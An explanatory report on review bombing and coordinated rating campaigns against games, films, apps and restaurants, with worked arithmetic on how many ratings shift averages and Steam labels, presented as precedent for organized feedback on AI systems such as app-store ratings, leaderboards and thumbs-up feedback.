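# Review bombing and coordinated rating campaigns as precedents for organized AI feedback

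## What a coordinated rating campaign is, and where AI systems collect ratings

A review bomb is a sudden surge of ratings by people acting together to move a score or send a message. Most review bombs are negative. The best-known ones targeted video games, but people have also review-bombed films, television series, restaurants and phone apps. Developers of AI systems now collect ratings too, through app stores, public rankings of models and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers. People can coordinate these ratings much as they can coordinate reviews on a product page.

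### The campaign against *Spore*

One of the earliest campaigns to be called review bombing hit the game *Spore* on Amazon in September 2008. *Spore* was a long-awaited game by Will Wright, the designer of *SimCity*. Electronic Arts (EA) published it with SecuROM, a form of digital rights management (DRM), which is software that restricts what buyers can do with a copy they have paid for. According to Engadget's *Amazon users slam Spore for DRM* (2008), buyers could activate the game three times and then reportedly had to phone EA for more activations, and uninstalling the game did not restore one. EA had first proposed a harsher rule, a new activation every ten days, but dropped it, according to ABC News' *EA Delivers Spore De-Authorization Tool, Keeps Activation Limit* (2008). A cracked copy with no limits was circulating within a day of release, according to Den of Geek's *Has Spore been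 destroyed by its own DRM?*, so the restriction affected the people who had paid for the game.

On 7 September, *Spore losing the DRM Fight* (Benenson, 2008) reported 14 one-star reviews of Spore on Amazon and six with four or five stars. Two widely read sites, BoingBoing and Kotaku, linked to the blog post, and Benenson updated the figure to 144. Kotaku counted just over 100 reviews when it wrote, nearly 90 of them one-star. By 12 September the page had about 2,200 reviews, almost all negative.

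Ben Kuchera of the technology site Ars Technica wrote about the surge on 8 September and called it "review-bombing", one of the first uses of the term. He thought it was a nasty way to make the point. He argued that casual gamers who didn't know about the campaign might never read the reviews and would assume the game was bad.

The Spore backlash most likely began with people copying each other, and an organization joined afterwards. On the first day, Benenson, who opposed DRM himself, looked for a campaign page by Defective by Design, a group that campaigns against DRM, and found nothing. Den of Geek attributed much of the backlash to forum posts that urged people to go to Amazon, and Kotaku told its readers that a protest at the world's largest online retailer would do more than one on a message board. Defective by Design's *Spore and More* later asked existing Amazon customers to rate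 the game and tag it "defectivebydesign", when it already had 2,226 one-star reviews. "Acting together", in the definition above, has to include this looser kind of coordination, or it would exclude the case that helped give the practice its name.

The campaign had no visible effect on sales. *Spore* was Amazon's best-selling video game on 8 September, with an average rating of 1.5 stars, and it sold a million copies within the month, though nobody knows how many it would have sold with a better score. The effect on the publisher is easier to see. Milian (2008) reported in *Spore SecuROM copy protection system draws lawsuit* that EA apologized and raised the limit from three computers to five. In December, EA released a tool that let buyers free up an activation, but it kept the limit. The lawsuit was filed three days after the apology, so it can't have prompted the apology, but press coverage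 and direct complaints may have influenced EA as much as the ratings did.

Observers disagreed about whether any of this was fair, and the same disagreement has recurred with review bombs ever since. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Spore War* accepted protest ratings from players who had run into trouble with the DRM, but objected to the concerted effort. Commenters at the consumer site Consumerist disagreed about what the stars measure. One insisted that reviewers should rate the game, not the DRM. Others answered that Amazon sells products, that the DRM comes in the box, and that a good game in a bad package deserves a bad rating. Both positions are coherent, and which one is right depends on what the platform has told people the rating means. In its guidelines, Amazon asked only that reviews focus on specific features of the product, according to The Register's *Is Amazon censoring anti-DRM reviews?*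 (2008).

### Crowds, sock puppets and paid reviews

Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021), in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, describe a review bomb as a large, quick surge of reviews, coordinated by people who want to manipulate public opinion about the target. But they doubt that all bombers have this motive, since some may expect no influence and rate out of anger or because they think it is right. It seems better for a definition to leave the motive open.

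Coordination is also hard to measure because researchers usually see the ratings and not the planning. In *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings*, Coronado-Blázquez (2024) instead compared the average scores of professional critics and ordinary users on Metacritic. He flagged a PC game as a candidate for review bombing if it had at least five user reviews in English and the critics' average exceeded the users' by 4 points or more on a ten-point scale. The 68 games that qualified averaged 777 user reviews each, against 80 for the 5,152 other games. Almost none of the 68 dated from before 2010, and their numbers rise steeply from about 2015. The volume of reviews is consistent with coordination, but big releases attract more ratings anyway, and a game that thousands of buyers separately disliked would meet the same criteria.

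Vote brigading means calling on a group to vote together in an open online vote or rating. The term refers to the call, which need not be hostile, while "review bomb" refers to the surge of ratings. In 2014, for example, the actor Kirk Cameron asked his fans to rate his film *Saving Christmas* well on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The request provoked a wave of low ratings from people who disliked it, and the film ended up with one of the lowest user scores on the site. A counter-bomb is a surge of opposite ratings in response to a review bomb. Cantone and colleagues documented a large one from 2020 around the game *The Last of Us Part II*, where defenders of the game wrote reviews mainly to rebut other reviews.

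A sock puppet is one of several accounts run by a single person who poses as different people. In February 2020, one user lowered the Metacritic user score of a small game called *Kunai* from 8.1 to 1.7 within a day, using a string of accounts registered with new email addresses. The user wanted to show that a single person could do it. The game's developers had done nothing to anger players and did not understand why the score had fallen. Nobody could have told from the score alone whether the ratings came from one person or many.

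Most of the surge in reviews of *The Last of Us Part II* seems to have come from separate people expressing their own opinions. Among 51,120 reviews in English, Cantone and colleagues found 1,722, or about 3 percent, with crude signs of fakery, such as near-identical texts or usernames made only of digits. Careful fakes would escape those checks, so the true share could be higher. Some campaigns also combine real participants with extra accounts. Coronado-Blázquez describes campaigns planned on forums such as Reddit or 4chan whose members often use more than one account each.

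Paid fake reviews are a business, and most of them are positive. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes sellers who recruit reviewers through Facebook and reward five-star reviews on Amazon or Google with free products or commissions. It also describes specialized websites that coordinate people or bots to post such reviews. These reviewers are not acting on a grievance and often have no opinion of what they review. In the United States, the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), issued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, prohibits buying or selling fake reviews. It also prohibits paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The first cases under the rule came in spring 2026, against the makers of a supplement sold as making children taller and against a home-repair business that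 allegedly posted five-star reviews for local firms that did not exist.

The law on paid reviews is hard to apply to protests. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) summarizes the rule as treating a review as fake if the reviewer does not exist, never used the product, or materially misrepresents the experience. Someone who gave *Spore* one star while announcing that they refused to buy it would count as a reviewer who never used the product. But the same summary refers to fake reviews that a business writes, buys, sells or publishes, and individual players are not businesses. The platform, not the regulator, therefore has to decide how to handle unpaid protesters, and checking whether they are real people does not settle the question.

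### The path of a rating

Every rating travels the same way, whether it concerns a restaurant or a language model:

1. A person rates.
2. The platform records the rating.
3. A rule combines many ratings into an aggregate, the single figure that stands for all of them, such as a mean or a share of positive reviews.
4. The platform shows the aggregate, or uses it internally.
5. Someone acts on it: a buyer, the owner of the product, the platform itself.

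Benenson's early count illustrates the third step. With 14 one-star ratings and six ratings of four or five stars, the mean lies between 1.9 (if all six are fours) and 2.2 (if all six are fives), consistent with the two stars he saw. The rule applies regardless of why people gave their ratings, so a complaint about DRM and a complaint about dull gameplay each count as a one.

A campaign can ordinarily enter only at the first step, where its members do what any user can do, but in larger numbers and at the same time. The effect they want comes at the end of the path, where they may be trying to reach buyers or the owner. The resulting number can put off buyers, and it can also embarrass the owner into giving way, even if buyers never noticed it. In the case of *Spore*, the owner made at least a small concession although people kept buying the game.

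The fourth step also feeds back into the first, because people see the current score before they decide what to rate. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) simulates a single malicious reviewer among users who choose what to rate partly by the displayed averages. The damage was greatest where there were few honest reviews to begin with. This result comes from a minimal model rather than a real platform, but it is plausible that a low score can keep away people whose ratings would have corrected it.

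The platform, by contrast, can respond at nearly every step. It can restrict who rates, for example by accepting only verified ratings, which require proof of purchase, viewing or use. It can delete ratings after recording them. It can also keep them on the page but leave them out of the aggregate score. The game store Steam has done this since 2019 with what this report calls exclusion windows, periods whose ratings do not count towards the score. Finally, the platform can change how it displays ratings. In 2017, Steam began showing how a game's reviews had varied over time so that buyers could spot a short burst, meaning a period with far more ratings than expected from the product's history.

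Amazon's handling of *Spore* shows how deleting reviews can provoke more complaints. Consumerist's *Amazon Pulls Negative Reviews Of 'Spore,' Then Reinstates Them* (2008) recorded that roughly 2,200 reviews vanished from the game's page on 12 September 2008 and came back the same day. Amazon blamed a technical glitch, while Defective by Design credited public pressure for the return. In October the same thing happened to *Crysis Warhead*, another EA game with SecuROM. This time a spokeswoman told The Register that Amazon had safeguards that sometimes removed content that seemed questionable. The Register suspected that the system reacted to waves of one-star reviews. Amazon never confirmed that, and said it had not knowingly chosen to remove anything. Whatever the cause, the deletion drew press coverage, and customers who had complained about copy protection now also complained about censorship.

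### Where AI systems collect ratings

The most familiar channel is the app store. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and their competitors have phone apps, which users rate from one to five stars in Apple's and Google's stores, as they would any other app. Everyone who looks up an app sees its average rating, and both the developer and people deciding whether to install the app can act on it. The store's operator decides which ratings count. This is much like the *Spore* case, and the 2026 campaign that put ChatGPT's ratings in the news also used app store ratings.

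Public leaderboards collect ratings by asking people to compare models. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a question, receives answers from two models whose names are hidden, and votes for the better one. The site turns many such votes into a ranking. Its audience is narrower than an app store's, but each member has more influence on average. It includes companies choosing a model to build on, journalists, investors, and model developers, who advertise a high place. Hiding the names should make it hard to vote for a favourite, and whether it does is the central question in research on rigging these votes.

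In-product feedback consists of users' reactions to answers inside an AI product, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It is the least visible of the channels and produces no public score. Company staff may read the reactions as complaints, use them to compare versions of a model or, under some companies' terms, use them in training.

Two techniques make that last use possible. One is preference tuning, in which the developer trains the model on answers that people have judged, making preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely.

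A reward model is a separate model trained on human judgements to predict how much people will like an answer. Developers use its predictions to train the main model or to choose among the main model's answers.

In the third step of the path, a reward model replaces the averaging rule, which changes what a campaign could achieve. An average covers only one product, so a hundred extra one-star ratings lower the score of *Spore* and leave every other game on Amazon unchanged. A reward model generalizes from the answers people judged to answers nobody has judged, so slanted ratings on one subject might shift a chatbot's behaviour on others, or might have little effect among millions of ordinary signals. The person giving the rating can't find out which happened, because no displayed average changes and the company can train on the rating or discard it without anyone outside noticing.

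## Who takes part in rating campaigns, and what the campaigns have obtained

### The two camps around *The Last of Us Part II*

Sony released *The Last of Us Part II*, a horror game, on 19 June 2020. Important parts of the plot had leaked in April, so people had about two months to argue about the game before anyone could buy it. Some disliked how the writers had treated the hero of the first game. Others objected to the two female leads and the same-sex romance, which they saw as politics forced into a horror game. Within two days, the game had almost 30,000 user reviews on Metacritic and a user score of 3.5 out of 10. The score later settled at about 5.7, on a site where 7 is roughly average.

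Researchers probably know more about the participants in this campaign than in any other. Cantone and colleagues downloaded 65,466 written reviews on 1 August 2020. In January 2021 they checked the 51,120 accounts that had written in English and found that 79 percent had reviewed nothing else on Metacritic.

Thousands of accounts that posted only one rating could be sock puppets, or newcomers who heard about the fight and signed up to join it. Cantone and colleagues lean towards newcomers, and their table of scores offers some support. One-off accounts were slightly more common among the game's defenders, since 16 percent of the accounts that gave a 10 had reviewed something else, compared with 20 percent of those that gave a 0. If throwaway accounts had produced the review bomb, they should be concentrated among the zeros. Still, there may have been sock puppets on both sides, and Metacritic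 may have deleted the most obvious fakes before August.

About 70 percent of the English reviews gave a 0, a 1 or a 10. The very low scores came mainly in the first four to six days, and the tens arrived more steadily over the following weeks. Some reviewers who gave a 10 wrote that the game didn't deserve one and that they were making up for the zeros. In the average, the two camps nearly cancelled out. If one removes every 0, 1 and 10, the remaining 15,110 reviews average 5.4, compared with 5.0 for the full set. (The people in the middle had also seen the fight, so 5.4 isn't a clean estimate of the score without it.)

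Cantone and colleagues used word lists to identify reviews that mentioned four themes: politics, LGBTQ people (slurs included), technical matters such as graphics and story, and "meta-opinions", or opinions about other people's opinions. Political words appeared in 14 percent of the reviews, and those reviews gave the game 3.05 on average. Meta-opinions appeared in 39 percent, and these reviews were the only group in which tens outnumbered zeros and ones, so many of the game's defenders were responding to other reviewers.

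Cantone and colleagues call the ratings ideology-driven in their title, but their counts make that less certain. Of the 27,236 reviews that scored the game 5 or lower, about 26 percent contain any word from the political or LGBTQ lists, while 38 percent contain only technical words. They suspect that some bombers hid political motives behind complaints about the plot, since purely technical reviews made up a larger share of the reviews scoring 0 or 1 in later weeks. They may be right, but quite a few people may simply have disliked the story. It's hard to see how word counts could contradict the theory if political words are treated as evidence of ideology and their absence as evidence of concealed ideology.

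### Protest ratings and lies

Cantone and colleagues rely on a philosophical distinction between judgements of fact and judgements of value. Anyone with a copy of the game can check a reviewer's claim that the frame rate drops during fights, which is a judgement of fact. Testing can't settle whether a company treats its customers with contempt or a story insults its audience, because those are judgements of value. Methods for catching fake reviews are designed to detect deception, and a person who gives a 0 out of moral anger isn't deceiving anyone if the review says so. Not all of these reviewers wrote slogans, and reviews that mixed moral and technical points had some of the richest vocabulary in the set.

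This is a reason not to treat every review bomber as a liar, but more of them are dishonest than it might suggest. Someone who complains about bugs in a game they never played is lying about a fact. A defender who thinks the game deserves an 8 but gives it a 10 is giving a dishonest score, even if the text of the review is honest. Some of the people who gave zeros presumably scored the game lower than they thought it deserved. Metacritic calculates its average from the scores alone, so honest text doesn't correct for an exaggerated score.

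### Campaigns by one person

In February 2020, one person using many accounts sharply lowered the Metacritic user score of the video game *Kunai*. Metacritic had no policy at the time for recognizing or handling review bombs.

That same month, one person also attacked the detective game *AI: The Somnium Files*, lowering its user score from 8.2 to 1.9 in a day. The attacker first claimed on a games forum to be exposing the weakness of Metacritic's system, but later admitted to being upset that the game treated A-set, a character from its promotional videos, badly. Both motives may have been real, but anyone who relied on the first explanation would have missed the grudge.

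The defence had a bigger effect than the attack. Before anyone knew the cause, the game's director, Kotaro Uchikoshi, asked fans on social media for help, and they posted positive reviews. Metacritic then deleted the attacker's ratings and kept the fans' ratings. The game ended up well above its earlier score and was for a while the site's top-rated Nintendo Switch game of all time. Uchikoshi's appeal was understandable, but it was vote brigading in the sense of the previous section. Because the people who answered it were real, a platform that deletes only fake ratings will not undo a counter-campaign like this one.

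One person can also run a campaign out of self-interest. In 2023, a fantasy author used several accounts on the book site Goodreads to give low ratings to other fantasy authors' books, so that her own forthcoming book would do better by comparison.

Usually, though, nobody admits to taking part, and outsiders have to guess who did. When *Grand Theft Auto VI* came out in November 2026, critics gave it an average of 99 out of 100, while its Metacritic user score fell as low as 3.7 out of 10 the day after release, then recovered to around 5.6. ynet's *ציון 99 מהמבקרים, אפס מאלפי גיימרים* relays findings by Forbes about the negative reviews. Some came from new accounts that had done nothing except give the game a 0, and some from people who admitted they hadn't played it. Others contained text apparently written by a chatbot, in places with the user's instructions still attached. Some accounts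 had given *Grand Theft Auto VI* a 0 and a new remake of *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* a 10, and some of those accounts had rated nothing else.

Some *Grand Theft Auto* fans concluded that Nintendo fans had given *Grand Theft Auto VI* its zeros, and retaliated with low scores for the *Zelda* remake and older classics. The remake's user score dropped from 9.6 to 8.7. One reviewer quoted in *Grand Theft Auto 6 Controversy Sparks Retaliatory Review Bombing on Metacritic* (Contreras, 2026) wrote, "Since they review bombed Grand Theft Auto 6, I suppose we should retaliate." Fans of the classics answered with perfect scores. Yet according to Contreras, only a handful of the negative reviews of *Grand Theft Auto VI* had mentioned *Zelda* or the other old games. ynet stresses that there was no proof that *Zelda* fans had started the conflict or that anyone had organized the zeros.

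People who had bought the game rated it much higher. PlayCentral's *GTA 6* (2026) compared Metacritic, where anyone can rate a game, with Sony's German PlayStation Store, where only confirmed owners can. Owners gave the game an average of 4.84 out of 5 across more than 184,000 ratings, and only 3 percent gave it one star. The gap doesn't measure how many of the Metacritic ratings were fake, because people who buy a game in its first days mostly expect to like it, but it does suggest that a large share of the zeros came from people who hadn't bought the game.

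### What sets people off

Campaigns against games often come from customers who dislike the terms of a purchase. Besides copy protection, they have protested against price rises in particular regions (*Crusader Kings II*, 2017) and a missing Chinese translation (*Nier: Automata*, 2017). In 2019 they protested because *Borderlands 3* would be exclusive to the Epic Games Store for its first six months. Epic's store had no user reviews, so they rated down the older *Borderlands* games on Steam. In principle, a game's owner can do something about most of these complaints.

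For films and series, the trigger is more often casting, politics or a national grievance, and the ratings often come before release, when almost nobody has seen the work. *The Promise*, a film about the Armenian genocide, received a flood of one-star votes on the film site IMDb before it opened, and Armenians responded with many high votes. In 2014, Bangladeshis objected to how the opening narration of the Indian film *Gunday* described the creation of their country. Its rating fell to 1.4 out of 10 on more than 44,000 votes, 91 percent of them one-star. Filmmakers can hardly recast a finished film, so campaigners can punish them or put off audiences but have little to bargain for.

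Rating campaigns occasionally aim to secure a place in a ranking. In February 2026, fans of *Breaking Bad* gave low ratings to an episode of *A Knight of the Seven Kingdoms* so that their favourite, "Ozymandias", would remain the only episode with a perfect 10 on IMDb. Viewers of *A Knight of the Seven Kingdoms* retaliated, and "Ozymandias" fell to 9.5.

Campaigns against apps tend to start when an app stops people from doing something or makes them do something. The trading app Robinhood received over 100,000 negative reviews in January 2021 after it restricted purchases of certain stocks, and its rating on Google's store fell from four stars to one. In April 2020, pupils stuck at home during the pandemic gave low ratings to Google Classroom, which delivered their schoolwork, because of a widespread claim that a low enough rating would make the stores remove it. Campaigners sometimes target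 the wrong app. In 2021, people angry about malware in one barcode scanner gave one-star ratings to a different, harmless one.

Rating campaigns against restaurants usually follow a news story, and most of the raters may never have eaten there. CNA's *Eat First backlash* describes an April 2026 case in Singapore. The site Mothership reported on a Sunday that Eat First, a Cantonese restaurant, had charged a family S$2 (about US$1.60) for bringing their own water. Scores of people left one-star reviews attacking the policy, and within 24 hours the restaurant's Google rating fell from 4.2 to 2.5. By Wednesday night it had risen to 3.2, partly because newer reviewers defended the restaurant's right to set its rules or criticized the pile-on. As with *The Last of Us Part II*, some people were rating in response to other people's ratings.

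Lawyers interviewed by CNA described a distinction in defamation that resembles the one between fact and value. A reviewer may write that the food was bad, even in blunt or exaggerated terms, but could be liable for falsely writing that the restaurant served raw chicken, because that is a concrete allegation. A one-star rating over the water charge would therefore generally be safe. Suing over false claims is still difficult, because the business has to identify an anonymous reviewer and may be unable to establish whether that person ever ate there. One lawyer added that an aggressive response could hurt the restaurant's reputation more than the reviews did.

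### *Helldivers 2* and the account requirement

Sony published the cooperative online shooter *Helldivers 2* in February 2024, and players on Steam generally rated it highly. At the start of May, Sony announced that everyone who played it through Steam would need an account on its online service, the PlayStation Network. The rule would apply to new players from 6 May and existing players from 30 May. Sony said the accounts would let it protect players and ban those who spoil the game for others, and that technical problems had kept it from enforcing the rule at launch.

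Players worried about the security of the PlayStation Network, but the larger problem was that the service doesn't exist in many of the countries where Steam had sold the game. The developer, Arrowhead Game Studios, said people there should not be affected, but Sony began withdrawing the game from sale in those countries. Within 48 hours of the announcement, Steam users had posted about 200,000 negative reviews. Four days after the announcement, Sony said it had heard the players' feedback and would drop the requirement.

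The players then organized to repair the score. They called the effort Operation Clean Up, modeled it on the orders the game issues to its whole community, and asked one another to remove their negative reviews or replace them with positive ones.

The reviews may have caused Sony's reversal, but the timing fits other explanations too. Players were also demanding refunds, which cost a company money directly, unlike negative reviews, though there seems to be no public count of how many they got. The games press covered the dispute throughout. Sony had also sold the game in countries where players could not open the account it now required, a problem that would have existed without any reviews. Enforcing the rule meant locking out those paying customers, and withdrawing the game from sale meant giving up future ones. Sony's statement credited feedback in general and didn't separate the reviews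 from the rest.

The reviews most likely helped, mainly because anyone could count them. The press could easily report 200,000 reviews in two days, whereas only the companies involved can see how many people asked for refunds. The reviews therefore caused some of the press coverage, so the two are not competing explanations. Separating their effects would require records of Sony's internal discussions, or a comparable dispute in which players demanded refunds without a rating campaign.

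Sony also had something to gain by giving in, because most of the reviewers were customers who were able and willing to change their reviews. Meeting the obvious demand doesn't always help a studio. In 2019, Chinese players found a poster in the Taiwanese game *Devotion* that mocked China's leader, Xi Jinping. The studio removed it in its next update, but the negative reviews kept coming, and the studio ended up cancelling its publishing deals and withdrawing the game. Chinese politics probably influenced that outcome more than the review scores did.

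### Which demands succeed

Several other companies have backed down during a review bomb. In July 2024, Electronic Arts announced that players of *Apex Legends* could no longer buy its seasonal reward packages, known as battle passes, with currency earned in the game. The game's recent reviews on Steam fell to "Overwhelmingly Negative", and the company restored the old option in less than three weeks. The developers of *War Thunder* reversed an unpopular change to the game's economy in 2023 and apologized. The developer of *Stardew Valley* went back to an earlier Chinese translation in 2024. Capcom removed new copy protection from *Resident Evil Revelations* the same year, but said the software would return once its performance problems were solved.

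Each of these campaigns asked a company to undo one recent decision, which the company could do quickly. The #Keep4o campaign, in which users asked OpenAI to keep an older model available, also made a specific request that was within the company's power. Campaigns that asked for something expensive or already lost did worse. When *Overwatch 2* came to Steam in 2023 and became the worst-rated game there, many reviewers complained about story missions that its maker, Blizzard, had promised and then cancelled. The game's director wrote that he understood, but that the project had been too ambitious to deliver. Most of the companies that gave in ran online games and needed players to keep coming back and spending money, so they may have worried more about losing players than about the score.

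This pattern comes from a biased sample. Lists of review bombs depend on press coverage, and the press is more likely to cover a campaign that made a company back down than one that changed nothing. Valve, the company that runs Steam, intervened against 44 review bombs on its store in 2019, but only a handful of that year's Steam campaigns appear in the usual lists. Without knowing how the others ended, nobody can say what share of campaigns gets results, but the well-known cases almost certainly make that share look too high.

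### Effects on sales

The evidence on whether review bombing reduces sales is weak. Steam Spy, a site that estimates the sales of games on Steam, found that review bombing generally has little effect on a game's sales and may increase them through publicity. It also suggested that a campaign can be a symptom of lost goodwill, which may hurt a publisher for longer. But Steam Spy relied on estimates, because Valve doesn't publish sales figures for individual games. It also had no control group, which matters because a game that attracts thousands of angry reviews is usually one that many people already know and want, as *Spore* was. Lost goodwill may also reduce sales of the publisher's next game, which a comparison of the current game's sales before and after the campaign would miss.

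Early sales of *Grand Theft Auto VI* reflect demand for the game but can't show whether the review bomb had any effect, because they all came before the first low ratings. PlayCentral noted that the low user score had no apparent influence on the game's commercial success, citing 32.5 million copies sold before release and estimated revenue of $3.79 billion by the end of 19 November. Metacritic makes users wait 36 hours after a release before they can post reviews, and it opened them for this game on 20 November.

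There is better evidence that ratings matter for restaurants. AllHipHop's *Austin restaurant owner gets controversial 1-star review on Google* cites a Harvard Business School study that found one additional Yelp star increases a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9 percent. Independent restaurants account for the effect, and chains don't seem to benefit, plausibly because customers already know what a chain serves but have little besides ratings to judge an unfamiliar independent restaurant.

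If the Yelp figure applied directly to Eat First, which lost 1.7 stars in a day, the restaurant would have lost roughly 8 to 15 percent of its revenue. That estimate is probably too high, because the rating recovered by 0.7 stars within days and anyone who looked the restaurant up that week could have read that the dispute was about two dollars for a bottle of water. But the publicity may also have driven away customers who never looked at the rating. A small game studio probably has more in common with an independent restaurant than with the makers of *Grand Theft Auto*, because user reviews are often its only way of getting noticed on Steam, but nobody seems to have measured what a review bomb costs such a studio.

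## How few ratings it takes to move a score

How far a campaign can move a product's score depends mostly on how many people have already rated the product and on how the platform combines the ratings. Suppose a product has 10,000 ratings with an average of 4.5 stars: 7,000 people gave it five stars, 2,000 gave four, 400 gave three, 200 gave two and 400 gave one.

### Averages

If a product has n ratings with a mean of a, the stars add up to na. Each new one-star rating adds one star to that total and one rating to the count, so after m of them the mean is

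(na + m)/(n + m).

Setting this equal to a target t and solving for m gives the number of one-star ratings that bring the mean down to t:

m = n(a − t)/(t − 1).

That means the invented product would need about 1,667 one-star ratings to fall to 4.0, 7,500 to fall to 3.0 and 25,000 to fall to 2.0. Each one-star rating lowers the mean less as the mean gets closer to one.

The number of people required grows in proportion to the number of existing ratings, so 17 people can move the score of a product with 100 ratings as far as 1,667 people can move the score of one with 10,000. On Metacritic, where the lowest score is 0, fewer than four new zeros for each existing rating would explain *Kunai*'s fall from 8.1 to 1.7.

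Campaigners who have already rated the product can lower its score more by changing their ratings than newcomers can by adding ratings. If 1,250 of them switch from five stars to one, the mean falls to 4.0.

Repairing a high score takes many more people than damaging it. A one-star rating is 3.5 below a mean of 4.5, and a five-star rating is only 0.5 above it, so it takes seven new five-star ratings to offset each one-star rating. Offsetting the ratings of 1,667 attackers would take almost 11,700 fans. A company therefore has good reason to want the attackers' ratings deleted, or to persuade the attackers to change them.

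### Percentages and labels

Steam asks players only whether they recommend a game, and Valve (2016) described the resulting score as the percentage of reviews that are positive. If 95 percent of a game's 10,000 reviews are positive, 3,572 new negative reviews lower the score to just under 70 percent, or 9,500/(10,000 + 3,572). If existing reviewers switch from positive to negative instead, 2,501 switches are enough.

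The 70 percent line matters because Steam turns percentages into labels. According to FirstLook's guide for developers, *How many Steam reviews does your game need at launch?*, a game with at least 500 reviews is labeled "Overwhelmingly Positive" at 95 percent. A game gets a blue "Mostly Positive" label from 70 percent and a yellow "Mixed" label below that. "Mixed" extends down to 40 percent, according to *User Reviews* in Steamworks Documentation, Valve's guide for developers.

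A change in the percentage too small for most buyers to notice can therefore change the label they see and its colour. If 71 percent of a game's 10,000 reviews are positive, 143 more negative ones take it to "Mixed". Quite a few games are close to a cut-off. In 2016, Valve stopped counting reviews by people who had activated a game with a code from outside Steam, and the label changed for about 14 percent of games, mostly because they were already at a cut-off.

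Players say the labels affect whether they buy. Carless (2026), in *Will fewer people buy your Steam game due to player reviews?*, surveyed about 3,800 committed Steam users. About 20 percent said "Mostly Positive" would make them less likely to buy a game, and another 31 percent said the same of "Mixed". By those answers, a drop from "Overwhelmingly Positive" to "Mixed" would make about half of them less likely to buy.

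People may not do what they say in a survey, though. Operation Sports' *A new report shows just how much Steam reviews matter* describes marketing data from Gamesight, which followed one game for 21 months and found that a larger share of potential buyers bought it when its review label was better. But the game may also have been better in those months. Valve, which can see every purchase, writes in the Steamworks Documentation that it hasn't found a correlation between review bombs and buying. It gives no figures, and the page is meant to reassure developers, so this is weak evidence too. Both findings could be true if buyers recognize a sudden surge of reviews and disregard it.

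Changing how Steam itself promotes a game is harder. A game's score doesn't affect how prominently Steam's algorithms show it unless the score falls below 40 percent. The invented game would need 13,751 negative reviews to fall below that threshold, more than all the reviews it had before the campaign.

Splitting reviews into groups makes each group's score easier to move. According to PC Gamer's *Steam launches language-specific review scores*, a game with more than 2,000 reviews can now have a separate score for each language with at least 200. If 95 percent of 200 reviews are positive, 72 more negative ones bring the positive share below 70 percent. Scores for an AI system's answers would likewise be easier to move if feedback were grouped by topic. But separate scores keep a campaign in one language from changing the main label that everyone else sees, although Carless notes that such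 a campaign still lowers the score for recent reviews.

### The people who choose to rate

The n in these formulas counts people who rated the product, and most buyers don't leave a rating. Carless, in *How that game sold on Steam, using the 'NB number'*, collected sales figures from the developers of 237 games and found a median of 58 copies sold per review, or 38 for games launched in 2020. At those ratios, a game with 10,000 reviews has sold between 380,000 and 580,000 copies, and the 3,572 people who could move its rating to "Mixed" are less than 1 percent of its buyers. The share may be slightly higher, about 1.2 percent, for a well-liked game, because an analysis at Game Developer found only about 30 sales per review among games with more than 90 percent positive reviews.

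So a campaign needs roughly one buyer in a hundred to move the score on Steam, where only buyers' reviews count towards it. On a site that lets anyone rate, people who never bought the product can take part too.

Platforms can make campaigns harder by getting more ordinary users to rate. In 2019, Steam began asking people who had played a game for a while whether they wanted to review it, and the number of new reviews rose from around 17,000 to 70,000 a day, according to PCGamesN's *Steam games got 300% more user reviews after the Library update*. If a game gets four times as many ordinary reviews, a campaign needs four times as many people to have the same effect. The prompt also reaches angry players, but they would probably have written a review anyway.

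The people who rate without being asked aren't a random sample of buyers. *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026), a survey of the research, describes two causes. People buy what they expect to like, so those who would have hated a product rarely get to rate it (acquisition bias). Buyers with strong feelings are also more likely to rate than buyers with moderate ones (under-reporting bias). In *The polarity of online reviews* (2020), Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl examined more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. They found that ratings on most platforms bunch at the extremes, and that an important reason is that people with extreme opinions are more willing to rate.

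*The weekend effect in online reviews* (Bayerl et al., 2025) found that weekend reviews are more negative, mainly because people who tend to write negative reviews are more likely to do so then.

This makes it hard to say what the accurate score would be without a campaign. The 4.5 was never the average opinion of everyone who bought the product, and recruiting more raters also changes it. Sterner describes an experiment in which Airbnb offered guests coupons for reviewing homes that had no reviews yet. The coupons brought in more reviews, but they were more negative on average than the ones guests wrote unprompted. Scores always depend on who chooses to rate, and a review bomb is an extreme case of that problem. It still does harm because it singles out one product, while ordinary self-selection affects competing products in similar ways.

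A lower score can also make later reviewers more negative. In *Social Influence in Online Reviews*, Di Lizia (2024) used the same 2019 change on Steam, which let people review a game without visiting the store page where its score appears. He compared reviews by the same people before and after the change, using 6.4 million reviews of 249 games. Before the change, when a game's score was 10 percentage points higher, the next review was 5.4 points more likely to be positive. Afterwards, it was only 2.8 points more likely, so seeing the score seems to have accounted for about half of the link between a game's score and its next review. Low scores made reviewers more negative, but high scores didn't make them more positive.

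If his estimate held for a sudden fall from 95 to 70 percent, each later reviewer who saw the score would be about 7 percentage points less likely to recommend the game. That would add about 70 negative reviews per thousand from people who had never heard of the campaign. But his data cover ordinary differences in score, and reviewers who know about a campaign may react against it, as the defenders of *The Last of Us Part II* did.

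### Other ways to combine ratings

A platform doesn't have to use the mean. The table applies five rules to the invented product with 10,000 ratings. For the last row, suppose 300 of those ratings came in the past 30 days, also with a mean of 4.5, and the whole campaign falls within that period.

| Rule | Before | After 1,667 one-star ratings | After 7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.50 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
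| Median | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean (10% off each end) | 4.75 | 4.25 | 3.00 |
| Shrinkage towards 4.0 (weight 100) | 4.50 | 4.00 | 3.01 |
| Mean of the last 30 days | 4.50 | 1.53 | 1.13 |

The median is the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted from lowest to highest. Since 9,000 people gave the product four or five stars and 1,000 gave it fewer, 8,000 attackers only make the two groups equal, and one more guarantees a median below four. The median then falls quickly, reaching one star at just over 9,200 attackers.

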